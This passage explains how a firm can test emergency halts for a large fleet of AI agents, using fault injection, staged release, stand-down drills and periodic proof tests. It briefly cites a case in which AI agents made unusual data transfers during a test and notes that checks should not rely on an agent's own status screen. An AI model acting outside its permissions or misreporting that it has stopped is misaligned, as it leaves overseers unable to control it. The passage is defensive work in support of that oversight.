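Researchers have only recently begun to inject faults into groups of AI agents. In May 2025, the doctoral project *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* still described this approach as largely unexplored. Three experiments from 2026 are directly relevant to shared faults.

Yu and colleagues gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents. They compared an error in a shared input, which reached every agent using that input, with the same kind of error in one agent's input. They tested three models and six ways of organizing a team, such as voting, debate and a chain. Averaged over the six, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

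The largest model was the most accurate in every setup when no error was introduced, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. The shared error reached more agents and also gave them all the same false information, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from the agents making the same mistake. The combined effect is still what matters to a firm that wants to know what a bad feed will do.

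Zhou and colleagues tested when a team of agents can recover. In their main experiments, agents worked on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, in three arrangements. In one, evidence passed from a worker to a decision-maker through a single chain of agents. Another added a second, direct path between the two. A smaller follow-up added a protection that checked the evidence and fetched a fresh copy if something was wrong. The researchers then corrupted more and more of the paths. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18.

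| What the corruption reached | One path, without and with protection | Two paths, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery of evidence | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| The first delivery and the fresh copies | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every path | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both the protection and the second path worked every time until the same fault reached everything they relied on, and then neither helped. A team that had tested only the conditions in the first row would have concluded that its protection was excellent. With so few trials, 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%, but the change from 18 to 0 is too large to be chance.

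In the third experiment, the error began with a single claim and the agents spread it themselves. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, introduced one false statement and counted how many agents came to rely on it. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents did, depending on how they were connected. In the researchers' model, the error grows at first if

βρ > δ,

where β is the probability that an agent picks up the error from one source in a round of messages, and δ is the probability that it drops the error again. The number ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads from three others, ρ is 3. For a decentralized network, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the error would spread even if each agent had only one source.

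These experiments measured wrong answers and false beliefs, but none measured how many automatic halts fire together. They support injecting shared faults as well as individual ones, but the firm still has to find out how its own 1,000 agents would halt.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

A halt that works in a copy of the system may still fail in the real one, so the next step is to switch it on for a few real agents. Every later update to the halt should also go to a few agents first. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its security software to its customers' Windows machines all at once, and millions of them crashed.

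On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection data to Windows machines running its security software, and the update crashed millions of them. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that used 21 inputs, when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When a rule needed the 21st, the program tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.

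Several checks could have caught the faulty rule. The program that validated new rules had a bug and approved it. The consultancy Sologic notes that CrowdStrike's tests had never covered a rule that made real use of the 21st input. According to a company statement archived by Publicnow (2024), CrowdStrike also trusted the update partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked, including three it had released in April. Three successes are very weak evidence, because even if 63% of such releases were faulty, three in a row would still work 5% of the time.

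CrowdStrike already released changes to the program itself in stages, starting with its own computers, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* explains, but it did not do this for detection data. iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* adds that customers had no control over when they received this data, so it took effect on their machines immediately. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

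The company later began releasing detection data in stages, starting with a small "canary" group. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* lists other planned tests, including fault injection and checks that the company can withdraw an update. Cloudflare's outage also began with a data file. The firm with 1,000 agents should therefore treat a new threshold or a change in the feed's format as an update that can fail, even if the program itself hasn't changed.

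The size of the first group determines which defects it can reveal. One agent is enough to reveal a defect that crashes every agent, but a small group can easily miss a defect that affects only 5% of them. The group has to include agents from all three jobs, because a defect may affect only server agents. A trial that finishes before the end of the quarter will miss a defect that appears only then, however large the group is. A small group also can't show what happens when hundreds of agents halt together.

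Staged release has a particular drawback for safeguards, because agents that have not yet received an update lack its protection. CrowdStrike sent detection data separately from its program so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The need for speed justifies shortening the stages but not skipping them. CrowdStrike's faulty data crashed machines when they loaded it, so even a ten-minute trial on a few machines would have revealed the problem.

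### Live drills

The last test halts real agents while they work. Software companies call the general practice *chaos engineering*. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the method, in which engineers predict how a live system will cope with a fault, cause the fault and compare the result with the prediction. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, randomly shuts down servers to check that the system replaces them automatically. Amazon and Microsoft have adopted the practice too, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025).

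Shutting down one server at random tests for separate failures. To test for a correlated halt, the firm has to stop a whole cell or cut a feed that many agents use. It should first decide what level of errors or delays will lead staff to end the test, and check that they can end it even if the agents stop responding.

US stock exchanges hold industry-wide tests of the market-wide halt, and their rules require designated member firms to take part at least once a year. These tests can show whether the halt message reaches everyone and whether trading resumes in order. They could also measure delays such as the minute CME's staff needed to stop futures trading by hand in March 2020. Because nobody loses money in a test, it can't show how frightened traders behave as prices approach the threshold.

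Homeland Security Newswire calls for testing AI agents with a *stand-down drill*, which checks that an agent told to stop has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. It says organizations should run the drill while the agents are working as a team, before giving them access to real systems.

In a November 2026 commentary, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a similar drill for broadband companies. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a message waiting to go to a supplier. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently, without relying on the agent's own status screen, that the waiting actions have stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent had delegated are cancelled and the logs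 recorded everything.

The firm also needs a time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that people must be able to stop an unauthorized action within the time the work requires. It cites a case from 28 July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That may be fast enough for a research test, but the firm's invoice agents process 8,000 invoices in an hour.

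These proposals come with no reported results from a drill on a large group of agents. The steps are still sensible because they check the outcome at the systems the agents act on.

### How often to repeat a drill

A drill shows that the stop works on the day of the drill. It can fail the next day without anyone noticing, for example because a password expires or a network rule changes. Operators of chemical plants have the same problem with shutdown valves that may stay open for years. They run *proof tests*, operating the equipment at fixed intervals to find hidden failures.

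Let λ be the rate at which the stop fails and T the time between tests. A hidden failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next test reveals it. The share of time during which the stop would not work is therefore about

λT/2.

Suppose the stop fails once in ten years, so λ is 0.1 a year. It is then out of order about 5% of the time if it is tested every year, and about 0.4% of the time if it is tested every month.

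Monthly drills can be worth their cost. With three real faults a year, as in the replay, and a loss of $4 million for each one missed, a stop that is out of order 5% of the time costs the firm an average of $600,000 a year. If it is out of order 0.4% of the time, the average is about $50,000. A drill that halts the 40 invoice agents in one cell costs $4,000 at the earlier figure of $100 an agent, so monthly drills cost $48,000 a year. The server agents add little to this if they finish their current changes before they halt.

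The formula assumes that each test finds every failure, which a quick test may not. Suppose the monthly drill finds 80% of failures and only a full drill once a year finds the rest. The stop is then out of order for

0.8 × 0.1 × (1/12)/2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 1.3%

of the time. Most of this comes from the failures that the monthly drill misses, so a more thorough drill would help more than a more frequent one.

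Drills can also leave the stop out of order, because staff may disconnect it for a test and forget to reconnect it. In 2024, a mistake left over from earlier work disabled a generator's protection in a similar way. If this happens in one drill out of 200 and nobody notices until the next drill, the stop is out of order an additional 0.5% of the time, however often the firm tests it. Every drill should therefore end with a check that the stop is ready again.

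### A test plan for the firm

Suppose the firm uses the ten mixed cells from the earlier example, each with its own feed and a limit of 0.9. Invoice and stock agents halt immediately, while server agents have ten minutes to finish their current change. The firm could test this design as follows.

| Test | What the team does | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recalculates each cell's score for the last six months, which it did not use to choose the limit | Every known fault trips the affected cells, and at most one needless trip stops more than one cell |
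| Simulation | Halts one, two and three cells at the busiest hour | No other agent trips, and any invoices above the hourly limits wait in the queue |
| Shadow mode | Runs the detectors for 30 days, including the end of a quarter | No hour in which two or more cells would have tripped without a real fault |
| Fault injection | Injects the four feed faults in brief, lasting and intermittent form, at five levels of business | All 60 faults lead to the planned response, and no invoice is paid twice after the restart |
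| Staged release | Switches the halt on for ten agents for a day, one cell for a week, then one more cell a day | No crashes, no more false trips than in shadow mode, and staff can restore the old version within five minutes |
| Live drill | Halts a different cell every month and the whole fleet once a year | The bank receives no new payment more than ten seconds after the order, the old credentials fail, and all server changes end within ten minutes |

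The simulation matters because the cells share one queue of invoices, so halting some cells sends more work to the rest. The firm can halt two cells, which hold 80 invoice agents, without pushing the remaining agents over their hourly limit. Halting a third would push them over it and trip their breakers too, unless the queue held back the extra invoices.

Passing the shadow test would show only that joint false trips happen less than once every ten days, which is far too weak to rely on. The 60 injected faults provide most of the assurance about the feeds. The monthly drills test the central stop every time but each cell's own equipment only about once every ten months, so the yearly drill of the whole fleet is also needed.

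The firm should write down the criteria before testing starts, because staff under pressure to finish will be tempted to explain a failure away. If one of the 60 injected faults causes a bad response, the team should fix the cause and run all 60 again, since the repaired version is a new system with no test record. The team should also rerun them after a change of model, detector or feed. The supplier may change the model without warning, so Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest automatically checking the supplier's version number and reviewing the agent when it changes.

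The plan can't cover faults that nobody has imagined. After every real incident, the team should add the fault that caused it to the list of faults to inject and run the list again.
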